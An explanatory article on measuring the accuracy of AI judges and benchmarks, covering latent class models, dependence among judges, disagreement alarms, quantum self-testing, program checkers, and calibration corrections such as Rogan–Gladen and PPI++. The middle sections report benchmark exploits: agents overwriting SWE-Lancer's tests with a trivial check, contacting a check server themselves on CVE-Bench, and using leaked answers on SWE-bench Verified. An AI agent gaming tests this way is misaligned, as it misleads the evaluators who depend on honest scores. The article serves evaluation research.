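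Suppose the three judges in the example respond to an unusual layout, not to whether an answer is wrong. Of the 1,000 answers, 200 have that layout. Judge A flags 90% of those and 10% of the others, B flags 80% and 20%, and C flags 75% and 25%. This produces the same eight counts as before. Suppose also that only 50 answers are wrong, all with the unusual layout. The true share of wrong answers is then 5%, but the calculation still gives 20%. Judge A wrongly flags 215 of the 950 correct answers, so its specificity is 0.77, not 0.90.

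The calculation finds the division of the answers that best explains why the judges agree. Treating this as the division between right and wrong answers is an assumption, and in this example, no number of further answers would show that it is false.

*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that the problem is general. Statisticians had already developed models that allow tests to be dependent, but the user has to specify the form of the dependence. The wrong form can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and with only a few tests, the usual checks of model fit may not distinguish it from the right one. Two analysts could therefore report different accuracies from the same results, with no statistical reason to prefer either.

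Adding more tests helps less than the table suggests. Lewis and Torgerson explain that each dependence between tests is another unknown, which requires another independent number to estimate. Three tests in one population give seven independent numbers, and all seven are needed even if the tests' errors are unrelated. If the errors can be related in any way, there are 15 unknowns: seven for the patterns of results among cases with the condition, seven for the patterns among cases without it, and the prevalence. With more tests, there are still more than twice as many unknowns as independent numbers. This fits the proof by Chen and colleagues that a panel of AI models can't identify a prevalence without outside restrictions.

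In practice, researchers fill the gap with outside knowledge. Otero-Abad, Armua-Fernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, used four tests to look for a tapeworm in 300 foxes. One test was a search of the dead fox's intestine for worms. The researchers assumed it never gave a false positive, because the worms are hard to mistake for anything else. That left eight unknowns, but allowing for nine possible dependences between tests raised the total to 17, with only 15 numbers to estimate them from. The researchers took some values from earlier studies and dropped the dependences that came out at zero.

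They estimated that 59.5% of the foxes were infected and that the search for worms found 88.5% of infections, compared with the 98% suggested by earlier work. If this is right, the search is an imperfect reference standard in the same way that culture was for chlamydia. The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* supports using such models even when they are imperfect. It finds that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but is much better than wrongly treating one test as perfect.

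According to a summary by the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, Albert and Dodd later found that if even a small percentage of cases have a true reference result, the estimates change little whichever form of dependence the analyst assumes.

### How independent are AI judges?

AI judges can make the same mistakes because they share training data, have similar architectures or receive the same prompts, among other reasons (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026). Their paper, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, gives an example with three judges in which a method that assumes the judges err independently can choose the wrong label with near-certainty, even when it uses the correct accuracy for each judge. The method fails because it counts each agreeing vote as new evidence, although the votes largely repeat one another.

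A larger panel doesn't necessarily fix this. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, but the judges sometimes shift together toward the wrong answer. In this case, a method that assumes the judges are independent gets a fixed share of answers wrong, no matter how many judges are added.

Some developers ask a single judge the same question several times and combine the verdicts. To measure how much this helps, Zhang and Martinez gave seven open-weight models 250 items, each a reasoning question with a response that humans had marked as correct or incorrect. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

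The researchers measured how strongly a model's repeated verdicts on one item were correlated, separately for correct and incorrect responses. A correlation of zero would mean the ten verdicts were independent, and a correlation of one would mean they were always identical. On the 150 items split about evenly between correct and incorrect responses, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

If the correlation is ρ, N verdicts carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten verdicts were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts. The highest figure came from Qwen3-1.7B, the judge with the lowest correlation under the standard prompt. Twenty of its verdicts would be equivalent to 1.89 independent ones, and any larger number would still be equivalent to fewer than two.

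Zhang and Martinez then estimated each judge's accuracy from its verdicts alone and compared the results with the human labels. They did this in 42 settings, one for each combination of model, prompt and set of items. In all 42, a latent class model that assumed independence understated the judge's total error rate (the sum of its false-positive and false-negative rates), typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the true value.

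This is because a judge usually gave the same verdict all ten times, right or wrong. An error-prone judge whose mistakes were independent would be very unlikely to give ten identical verdicts, so the consistency raises the model's estimate of the judge's accuracy.

A model with one extra parameter for the correlation did better, and its estimates of the total error rate were typically off by 0.13. On the evenly split items, its 95% intervals contained the true prevalence in 19 of 21 settings. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.9, it estimated a total error rate of about 0.06 when the true rate was 0.25.

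The assumption that judges are better than chance failed too. In seven settings, all with the harder items and no reference answer in the prompt, the judge was no more likely to accept a correct response than an incorrect one. When Zhang and Martinez used the verdicts to rank these items by how likely they were to be correct, the ranking was worse than chance. They could not have detected this from the verdicts alone, because the verdicts fit equally well when the labels "correct" and "incorrect" are swapped.

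Different judges also share errors. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of AI agents' attempts at web tasks with verdicts from human experts and three AI judges. In that analysis, the dependence between judges was 0.41 to 0.70 even among attempts of similar length with the same true outcome, where zero would mean independence. Two of the judges were built on the same underlying model.

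They used simulations to estimate the bias that dependence can cause. In one, an agent succeeded on 52.5% of its tasks, and the three-judge calculation gave 50.2%. When they allowed for as much dependence as they had built in, the calculation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. That range contains the true rate but is about 18 points wide. With real judges, nobody would know how much dependence to allow for, because it can't be determined from their verdicts.

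In a separate simulation, the average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the dependence grew from zero to 0.231. A 3.4-point error hardly matters when deciding whether an agent succeeds about half the time, but it could reverse the ranking of two similar agents. The dependence reported for the real judges is higher, if the two figures are comparable, so the error may be larger in practice.

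### What disagreement can prove

Some conclusions hold no matter how the judges' errors are related. When two judges give different verdicts on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Judges A and B disagreed about 260 of the 1,000 answers, so they made at least 260 mistakes between them, and one of them made at least 130. These minimums hold whether the judges were responding to wrong answers or to an unusual layout.

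Corrada-Emmanuel, who worked out the possible scorecards for a single grader, uses the same kind of reasoning to build alarms for AI judges. The user sets a minimum standard, such as being right on more than 70% of the items of each kind. The alarm goes through every possible answer key and checks whether all the judges could have met the standard. If there is no key under which they all could have, at least one judge must have failed to meet it.

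His example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader reads two chatbot answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. The graders are GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators, who vote as a group.

| | First is better | Second is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose both graders must be right on more than two-thirds of each kind of comparison. GPT-4 chose the first answer only four times, so it can be right on at most four comparisons where the first answer is better. If there were six of these, GPT-4 would score at most 4/6, which is not more than two-thirds, so there can be at most five. Likewise, the creators' ten votes for the second answer limit comparisons of that kind to 14, and GPT-4's three ties limit true ties to four. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons,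 so no answer key lets both graders pass and the alarm is triggered.

If the standard drops to exactly two-thirds, the alarm stops. Under a key that favors the first answer in six comparisons, favors the second in 15 and has four ties, the creators could score 5/6, 10/15 and 4/4, and GPT-4 could score 4/6, 15/15 and 3/4. Corrada-Emmanuel says any standard above 46% would set off the alarm, and his shorter paper *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses a standard of 50%, but this key shows that both figures are too low.

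Human experts had also voted on these comparisons, and their votes show why the difference matters. By those votes, GPT-4 recognised only one of seven ties, and the creators chose the first answer in only one of the four cases where the experts preferred it. Both graders fell far below 50% on at least one kind of comparison, yet an alarm set at 50% would have stayed silent. A silent alarm means only that some answer key would let both graders pass, and that key may be wrong.

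The alarm can't identify which grader is at fault when it sounds, and it can't show that the test has a correct answer key. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, and some may have no right answer. Treating the experts' votes as a third grader doesn't settle the matter, because the experts may be at fault if the alarm then sounds.

If the judges agree on every item, the alarm can't go off, because their answers are consistent with all of them being right. They could also all be wrong on every item. The alarm becomes less useful as shared mistakes become more likely, as they do when judges share training data.

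## Are there tests that do certify both at once?

In quantum physics, only one kind of equipment can produce a certain pattern of agreement, so physicists who observe it learn both what their source emits and what their detectors measure. Agreement among a panel of AI judges doesn't certify both, because many different faults could cause it. Computing has another exception, because anyone can check some answers without trusting the program that produced them.

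### A game for two sealed devices

Suppose a laboratory buys a source that should emit pairs of entangled particles, whose measured properties are linked in ways that ordinary objects can't match. The laboratory needs good detectors to check the source, but it needs a good source to check the detectors. *Quantum Information Processing with Adversarial Devices* (2010) observes that nobody can test either one alone without apparatus they already trust. Physicists solve this by testing both at once, which they call *self-testing*.

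A simple test of this kind is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues describe it in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* as a game for two players, Alice and Bob. In a self-test, each player is a sealed device. In every round, a referee sends each device a random question, 0 or 1, and each device answers 0 or 1 without learning the other's question. The devices may follow a plan made in advance.

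| Alice's question | Bob's question | To win, the answers must |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | match |
| 0 | 1 | match |
| 1 | 0 | match |
| 1 | 1 | differ |

Without entanglement, the devices can win at most 75% of rounds. Suppose each device has a fixed answer to each question. The devices win in the first three rows only if all four answers are the same, but then they lose in the last row. So they can win in at most three rows out of four, for example by always answering 0. Switching at random between sets of fixed answers doesn't help, because no set wins more than 75% of the time.

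Two devices that share entangled photons can do better. Depending on the question each receives, Alice's device measures its photon's polarisation at 0° or 45°, and Bob's measures at 22.5° or −22.5°. For the right entangled state, the probability that the answers match is the squared cosine of the angle between the two measurements. In the first three rows the angle is 22.5°, so the answers match 85.4% of the time. In the last row it is 67.5°, so they match 14.6% of the time and differ 85.4% of the time. This 85.4% winning rate is the highest any quantum strategy can achieve.

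If two devices win 854 of 1,000 rounds, the referee can be almost certain that they share entanglement. Devices without entanglement would win that many rounds less than once in a trillion attempts.

### Why the maximum has only one explanation

Many combinations of source and detectors usually produce the same statistics, just as many combinations of prevalence and accuracy produce the same rate of positive results. In their review *Self-testing of quantum systems*, Šupić and Bowles (2019) explain that exceptions can occur when the statistics reach the limit of what quantum theory allows.

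The CHSH maximum is one of them. Score each answer as +1 or −1, and write A₀ and A₁ for the measurements that Alice's device makes in response to questions 0 and 1, and B₀ and B₁ for Bob's. Let S be the average of

A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁

The winning rate is 1/2 + S/8, so 75% corresponds to an S of 2, and 85.4% to an S of 2√2, or about 2.83. A little algebra shows that the shortfall from the maximum, 2√2 − S, equals 1/√2 times the average of

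((A₀ + A₁)/√2 − B₀)² + ((A₀ − A₁)/√2 − B₁)²

The average of a square cannot be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if both squares are zero. B₀ must then act on the shared particles exactly as (A₀ + A₁)/√2 does, and B₁ as (A₀ − A₁)/√2 does, so B₀B₁ = −B₁B₀ for those particles. A list of prepared answers could not satisfy this equation, because ordinary numbers give the same product in either order, but quantum measurements can if they are as incompatible as two polarisation measurements 45° apart. The same holds for Alice's measurements.

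The last step is to identify the state that the source produces. Šupić and Bowles use the four measurements to construct an operation that would transfer this shared state into two fresh quantum bits. Nobody has to carry out the operation, because the calculation shows that the two bits would always end up in the same maximally entangled state. A single winning rate therefore determines both the state and the measurements.

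The result leaves two things open. Rotating the state and the measurements together changes none of the statistics, and the particles may have other properties that the devices ignore. A self-test therefore can't show whether a device contains photons or atoms. Physicists say it determines the equipment up to a change of description.

Mayers and Yao named the method in their 2004 paper *Self testing quantum apparatus*. They used three angles for each device and proved that if all nine combinations give the predicted statistics, the source and both detectors must match their specifications. Other physicists had proved the CHSH result more than a decade earlier without using the term.

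### What a self-test still assumes

Šupić and Bowles list four assumptions behind most self-tests:

- Quantum theory correctly describes the experiment.
- The devices do not communicate during a round. If Bob's device could learn Alice's question, the pair could win every round, or win exactly 85.4% of them to imitate entanglement.
- The referee's choice of questions is free and unrelated to anything in the source or the devices. Devices that knew the questions in advance could cheat in the same way.
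- Each round is independent of the others and physically the same.

Playing the rounds separately can matter a lot, because devices without entanglement can coordinate their answers across rounds if the referee hands over all the questions at once. For ten rounds, *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) proves that their chance of winning all ten is then at most 12%. If they play one round at a time, it is at most 5.6%. Entangled devices can win all ten 20.5% of the time.

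Mayers and Yao stress that isolation is an assumption about what separates the devices, not about the devices themselves. This makes it easier to check, because a laboratory can place the devices too far apart for any signal to travel between them in time, without knowing anything about how they work.

Real experiments never reach the exact maximum, because equipment is noisy and the number of rounds is finite, but the mathematics also covers scores just below it. If S is 0.01 below the maximum, the mismatch between Bob's measurements and the ideal combinations of Alice's is at most about 0.1. A winning rate of 80% would still show that the devices share entanglement, but it would narrow down the shared state much less.

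Self-testing shows that one test can certify both an instrument and the thing it measures. But it needs two devices, since a single sealed device could contain an ordinary computer programmed to produce the expected statistics. It also needs a law of physics that limits what faulty devices can achieve. AI judges have no known equivalent of the 75% ceiling.

### Answers that carry their own proof

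If a program reports that 1,022,117 is 1,009 times 1,013, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers. The answer is right even if the program is full of bugs or its author guessed. But if the program reports that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself, multiplication can't confirm it.

The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general method in the late 1980s. Their *program checker* is a second program that runs after the first. It either certifies that the first program's answer is correct for that input or declares the program buggy, as *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) summarises it. The certificate covers only that answer, so later answers could still be wrong.

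A checker can sometimes confirm even a negative answer. A grant description on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the answer is yes, the program can supply the relabelling, which is easy to check. If the answer is no, the checker picks one of the two networks at random, scrambles its labels and has the program compare the result with the first network.

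If the networks are different, a correct program will always get this right. If they are the same, nothing in the scrambled copy shows which one it came from, so the program can do no better than guess. A program that had wrongly called them different would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. Like the physicists' referee, the checker must keep its random choice secret. Unlike Roxanne's check on her fuel gauge, this check is one a faulty program could easily fail.

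### Where the trust goes

A checker can have bugs too. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, describe the method as moving trust from a complex program to a simple checker. Their main example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. The checker must confirm that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input. Without the second check, a program that always returned a list of zeros would pass. To make that check quick, the program supplies a record of where each number came from, and the checker goes through it once.

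Their checker takes only 14 lines, and they used proof-checking software to prove it correct. It works for any sorting program that supplies the record. Checking results this way can take much less work than proving the whole program correct. For one 1,000-line component of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, the proof took 10,000 lines and more than a year of expert work. Making a similar component certify its own results took 200 extra lines and three weeks.

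*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) takes the same approach, using formal proofs to verify a checker that fits on one page. But someone could then doubt the tool that verified the checker, and *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) acknowledges that this could become "an endless loop of validations". It examines a computer proof that left a 27-gigabyte log of about 70 million steps. The plan is to derive a small checker from a formal proof and have that checker use the log as a guide without assuming the log is right. Readers no longer have to trust the huge search, but they do have to trust Coq, the software that checked the formal proof.

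Namjoshi and Zuck concede that no trusted core is likely to be completely trustworthy. They suggest running several different checkers on the same certificate, which helps as long as the checkers don't share a bug. Trusting a one-page checker is still much better than trusting the original program, because specialists can read the checker line by line.

The checker also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for sorting but not for instructions like "be helpful" or "do not deceive the user". Namjoshi and Zuck list tasks with imprecise definitions as an open problem for machine learning.

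### When a success is good evidence for both

Some tests of AI ability come close to the factoring example. If a model solves a problem that it could hardly have solved by accident, the success is evidence both that the model has the ability and that the test can detect it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability and, independently, a 50% chance that the test can detect it. The model always passes if both are true, and otherwise can pass only by chance.

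| | Before the test | After a success, flukes 1 in 1,000 | After a success, flukes 1 in 4 | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model able and test works | 25% | 99.7% | 57% | 0% |
| Model able | 50% | 99.8% | 71% | 33% |
| Test works | 50% | 99.8% | 71% | 33% |

When a model is unlikely to pass a test by luck, one success nearly establishes both that the model is able and that the test works. One correct answer to a four-option multiple-choice question establishes neither, because the model could have guessed. A failure rules out only the case in which the model is able and the test works, so the developer still can't tell an incapable model from a broken test. Senn found the same asymmetry between success and failure in drug trials.

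A "fluke" here includes any way to pass without the ability, such as guessing, exploiting a fault in the scoring, or remembering the answer. Guessing is often the least serious of these.

### The agent that did nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for benchmarks of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the scoring should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper assesses, seven violated the first requirement and seven violated the second.

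One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, tests agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should refuse these, and the task counts as a success if the agent leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged. It passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 35% on the airline tasks.

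The GPT-4o agent had probably done some useful work, but nobody could tell this from its score alone. An agent that does nothing is a negative control that takes almost no effort to run, and any developer can compare a benchmark's scores with that agent's score. Zhu and colleagues also recommend an automatic solver that completes every task correctly. This is a positive control, because if the solver fails a task, the task or its scoring must be at fault.

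Other faults can inflate scores even more. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a system the agent could use, but the agent could overwrite the files without the password. It could therefore replace the tests with a trivial check, such as whether 1 equals 1, and score 100% without solving anything.

Suspiciously consistent success can reveal a fault in a test. When Zhu and colleagues tried CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws, agents kept passing the check for one type of attack. The check recorded whether the target website had contacted a certain server, but the agents could contact that server themselves. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

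Scoring can also understate an agent's ability. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. By the time of the study, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one leading agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified had both kinds of error. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the unfixed code, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and whether everything else still works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three experts on each, to remove the faulty ones.

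Many faults survived the review. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the description doesn't require | 35.5% |
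| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. A model that fixes the bug correctly but chooses another name will fail.

The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the rate of faults across the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82. If passing those 82 required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so faulty tests may have accounted for much of the remaining gap.

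Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software may have gained this parameter around version 4.1, and that the hidden tests would check for it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that each model had seen some of the problems in training, but not how much this had raised its score.

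The 31 successes are very unlikely to be the result of guessing, but they are poor evidence of programming skill. Passing a problem that no honest solver should be able to pass suggests that the answer has leaked, so such a problem works as a negative control. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

The same benchmark also accepts wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found incorrect fixes passing the tests for 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's problems. Overly strict tests can therefore lower a score while lax tests and leaked answers raise it, and these errors need not cancel out.

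An ability test is most convincing when the problem is new, the model cannot reach the answer or the scoring system, and a simple check can recognise a correct solution. The first two conditions resemble the physicists' requirements that the devices neither know the questions in advance nor communicate. But this approach works only for properties that a model cannot display without having them. It can show that a model is able to factor large numbers, but not that a model has no hidden goal, because a model with one can give the same harmless answers as a model without one.

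## Can an AI judge be checked once and then used on every model?

No simple checker can confirm that a summary is faithful or that an agent treated a customer fairly. Developers often have an AI judge grade such work, and have people label a small sample of it to find out how often the judge is wrong. Reusing those error rates for every later model would save money on human labels, but it is safe only if the judge errs at the same rates on every model's answers. Developers can't tell whether it does from its verdicts on a new model.

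### The usual correction

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on informal fixes such as varying the prompt. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the judge's pass rate. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails), both measured on a human-labelled calibration set.

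Without a correction, the pass rate can overstate or understate a model's accuracy. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 30% of the answers from a model that is always wrong and 90% from a model that is always right. Its pass rate is too high for models with an accuracy below 75% and too low for models above that.

The correction saves less human work than one might expect. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a model's true accuracy is 70%, and people label 200 of its answers. The corrected score then has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, however many other answers the judge grades. Averaging the 200 human labels without using the judge gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to beat human labels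 alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. With judges like these, the method saves labels mainly when developers reuse one calibration set for many models.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction can still work when the calibration set and the new batch differ in accuracy. In their simulation, the new batch had a true accuracy of 50%, and the corrected score was right on average for calibration sets with accuracies anywhere from 25% to 75%. But they assume that the judge passes the same share of correct answers in both sets, and the same share of wrong answers. They justify this by saying that developers use the same judge and prompt each time, but one model's mistakes may still be harder to spot than another's. They acknowledge that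 the assumption can fail if the length or style of the answers affects the judge.

Another experiment applied the correction to six chatbots from Chatbot Arena. For each one, it calibrated the judge on a random 10% of that chatbot's comparisons and corrected the chatbot's score on the rest. The average error fell close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the win rate from human votes 95% to 99% of the time. These are good results, but every chatbot had its own calibration set, so the experiment did not test whether a judge calibrated on one chatbot can be used on another.

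### How a correction can reverse the order

Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on model A and then uses it on model B. B is less accurate than A, and instead of making obvious errors like A's, it writes fluent arguments with one false step. The judge accepts correct answers as often as before, but it now also accepts half of the wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 60% |
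| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Judge's pass rate | 69% | 74% |
| Pass rate corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 77% |

Of 1,000 answers from B, 600 are correct. The judge passes 540 of these and 200 of the 400 wrong ones, for a total of 740. The developer assumes a specificity of 0.8 and concludes that B is right 77% of the time. Having the judge grade more of B's answers would not reveal the mistake, because an accuracy of 77% and a specificity of 0.8 predict the same pass rate as the true figures.

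The correction even widened the false gap, from 5 points to 7. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why. If the formula uses the same pair of error rates for both models, it subtracts the same amount from each pass rate and divides both by the same Youden's J, here 0.7. The difference between the corrected scores is therefore the raw difference divided by J. As long as the judge is better than chance, a shared correction can't change which model scores higher, so if the raw scores rank two models in the wrong order, the corrected scores will too, by a larger margin.

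Ameur and colleagues give a formula for the error that reuse introduces. Write θ for the new model's true accuracy, Se₀, Sp₀ and J₀ for the judge's figures on the calibration set, and Se and Sp for its figures on the new model. With unlimited data, the corrected score is off by

[θ(Se − Se₀) + (1 − θ)(Sp₀ − Sp)] / J₀

For model B this is 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.7, or 17 points too high. The order reverses because 17 points is more than A's true lead of 10. Any specificity below 0.625 would have reversed it. A much smaller change is enough when the models are closer. If B's true accuracy were 68%, a fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.75 would put it ahead.

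### Labelling some of each model's answers

Other methods avoid the problem by using human labels of answers from the model under test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with one such method, prediction-powered inference (PPI). Suppose people label a random 200 of model B's answers and pass 118 of them (59%), while the judge passes 146 of the same 200 (73%). The judge's pass rate on this sample is 14 points too high. PPI subtracts those 14 points from the judge's 74% pass rate on the whole batch and estimates B's accuracy at 60%. It doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

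A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the whole batch − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The judge passed 74% of the whole batch but only 73% of the sample, which suggests the sample was slightly harder than average. Setting λ to 1 applies the full 1-point adjustment and gives the same 60% as plain PPI. PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise. For this judge on model B, λ is about 0.5, so the estimate is 59.5%. If the judge were no better than chance, λ would be near zero and the estimate would be close to the human pass rate.

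With 200 human labels and no judge, the estimate for model B has a standard error of 3.5 points. PPI++ reduces this to 3.1 by also using the judge's verdicts on thousands of other answers. Without the judge, the same reduction would take about 50 more human labels. The gain is modest, but the judge's poor specificity on model B no longer biases the estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that when people label a random sample of the cases under test, PPI and PPI++ are more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They checked this on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. With labels for a random 10% of the cases (40 to 50 votes per pair of models), PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gave almost uninformative intervals 76 to 96 points wide.

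The same experiment weakly suggests that a judge's accuracy depends on which models it compares. GPT-5.2 had a J of 0.46 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. With so few labels, though, chance could explain much of the difference.

PPI++ has an advantage because it uses labels from the model being evaluated. Fiedler shows that if a developer runs it on model B with labels from model A, the only λ that can give the right answer on average is 1/J, and with that λ PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction. A developer with no labels for the new model therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a better formula.

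### A reversal on a real benchmark

Fiedler looked for reversals on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. He tested two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. Each judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key. Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions for calibration. For the shared correction, he measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with an established one.

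Gemma was right on 76.6% of the biology questions and Qwen on 71.8%. The table shows each method's result for Gemma's 4.8-point lead.

| Biology questions | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Gemma's lead from raw pass rates | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Shared correction (labels for Qwen only) | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
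| Rogan–Gladen with labels for each model | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The shared correction ranked the better model far below the other, with 95% intervals that excluded zero for both judges. With Mistral Large, it estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, less than a third of the true figure. When the Rogan–Gladen formula used separate labels for each model, it no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but misestimated the gap. With Mistral Large, its interval ran from 5.9 to 23.7 points and narrowly missed the true gap, and doubling the number of labels did not fix this.

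Most of the difference between the two models was in sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge passed. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of this gap may come from a mismatch between the prompt and the answer key rather than from poor judging. The judge's instructions were to pass reasoning that was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key recorded only whether the final letter was right. If Gemma often reached the right letter through incomplete reasoning, the judge was following its instructions when it rejected those answers, even though the rejections counted as mistakes.

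Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology this check clearly showed a problem, since the difference was −0.29 for one judge and −0.35 for the other, and neither interval came near zero. But a small difference doesn't guarantee that one correction will work for both models. On the maths questions Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, and both intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. PPI++ came within about a point of the truth.

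J can also stay the same when a judge's error rates change. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8 on model A, and model B's confident style makes the judge more lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. J is 0.6 for both models, but the judge passes 10 percentage points more of B's answers, right or wrong, than it would with A's error rates. Correcting B's score with A's error rates divides this excess by 0.6, so the corrected score is about 17 points too high. Developers should therefore compare both error rates, which Fiedler also recommends reporting.

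A judge's large errors on two models sometimes cancel when the models are compared. On law questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, while the true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The gap between the pass rates was 2.5 points and the true gap was 2.6, so a developer who checked only the gap might have thought the judge was excellent.

### Judges that miss success in long attempts

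The problem may be worse for agents. A judge grades an agent by reading its trajectory, the record of its actions and their results, and some trajectories are far longer than others. The analysis of AgentRewardBench that Ameur and colleagues cite also shows how often each of the three judges recognised the attempts that human experts considered successful.

| Judge | Shortest third of attempts | Longest third of attempts |
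|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.48 |

A judge's accuracy can differ between agents even if it doesn't know which agent it is grading. GPT-4o recognises 83% of an agent's successes if 90% of them are short and the rest long, but only 62% if half are short and half long. In the same analysis, when a judge was calibrated on all agents but one, the corrected score for the remaining agent ranged from 19 points too low to 10 points too high. These figures don't prove that length causes the misses, because long attempts may also involve harder tasks.

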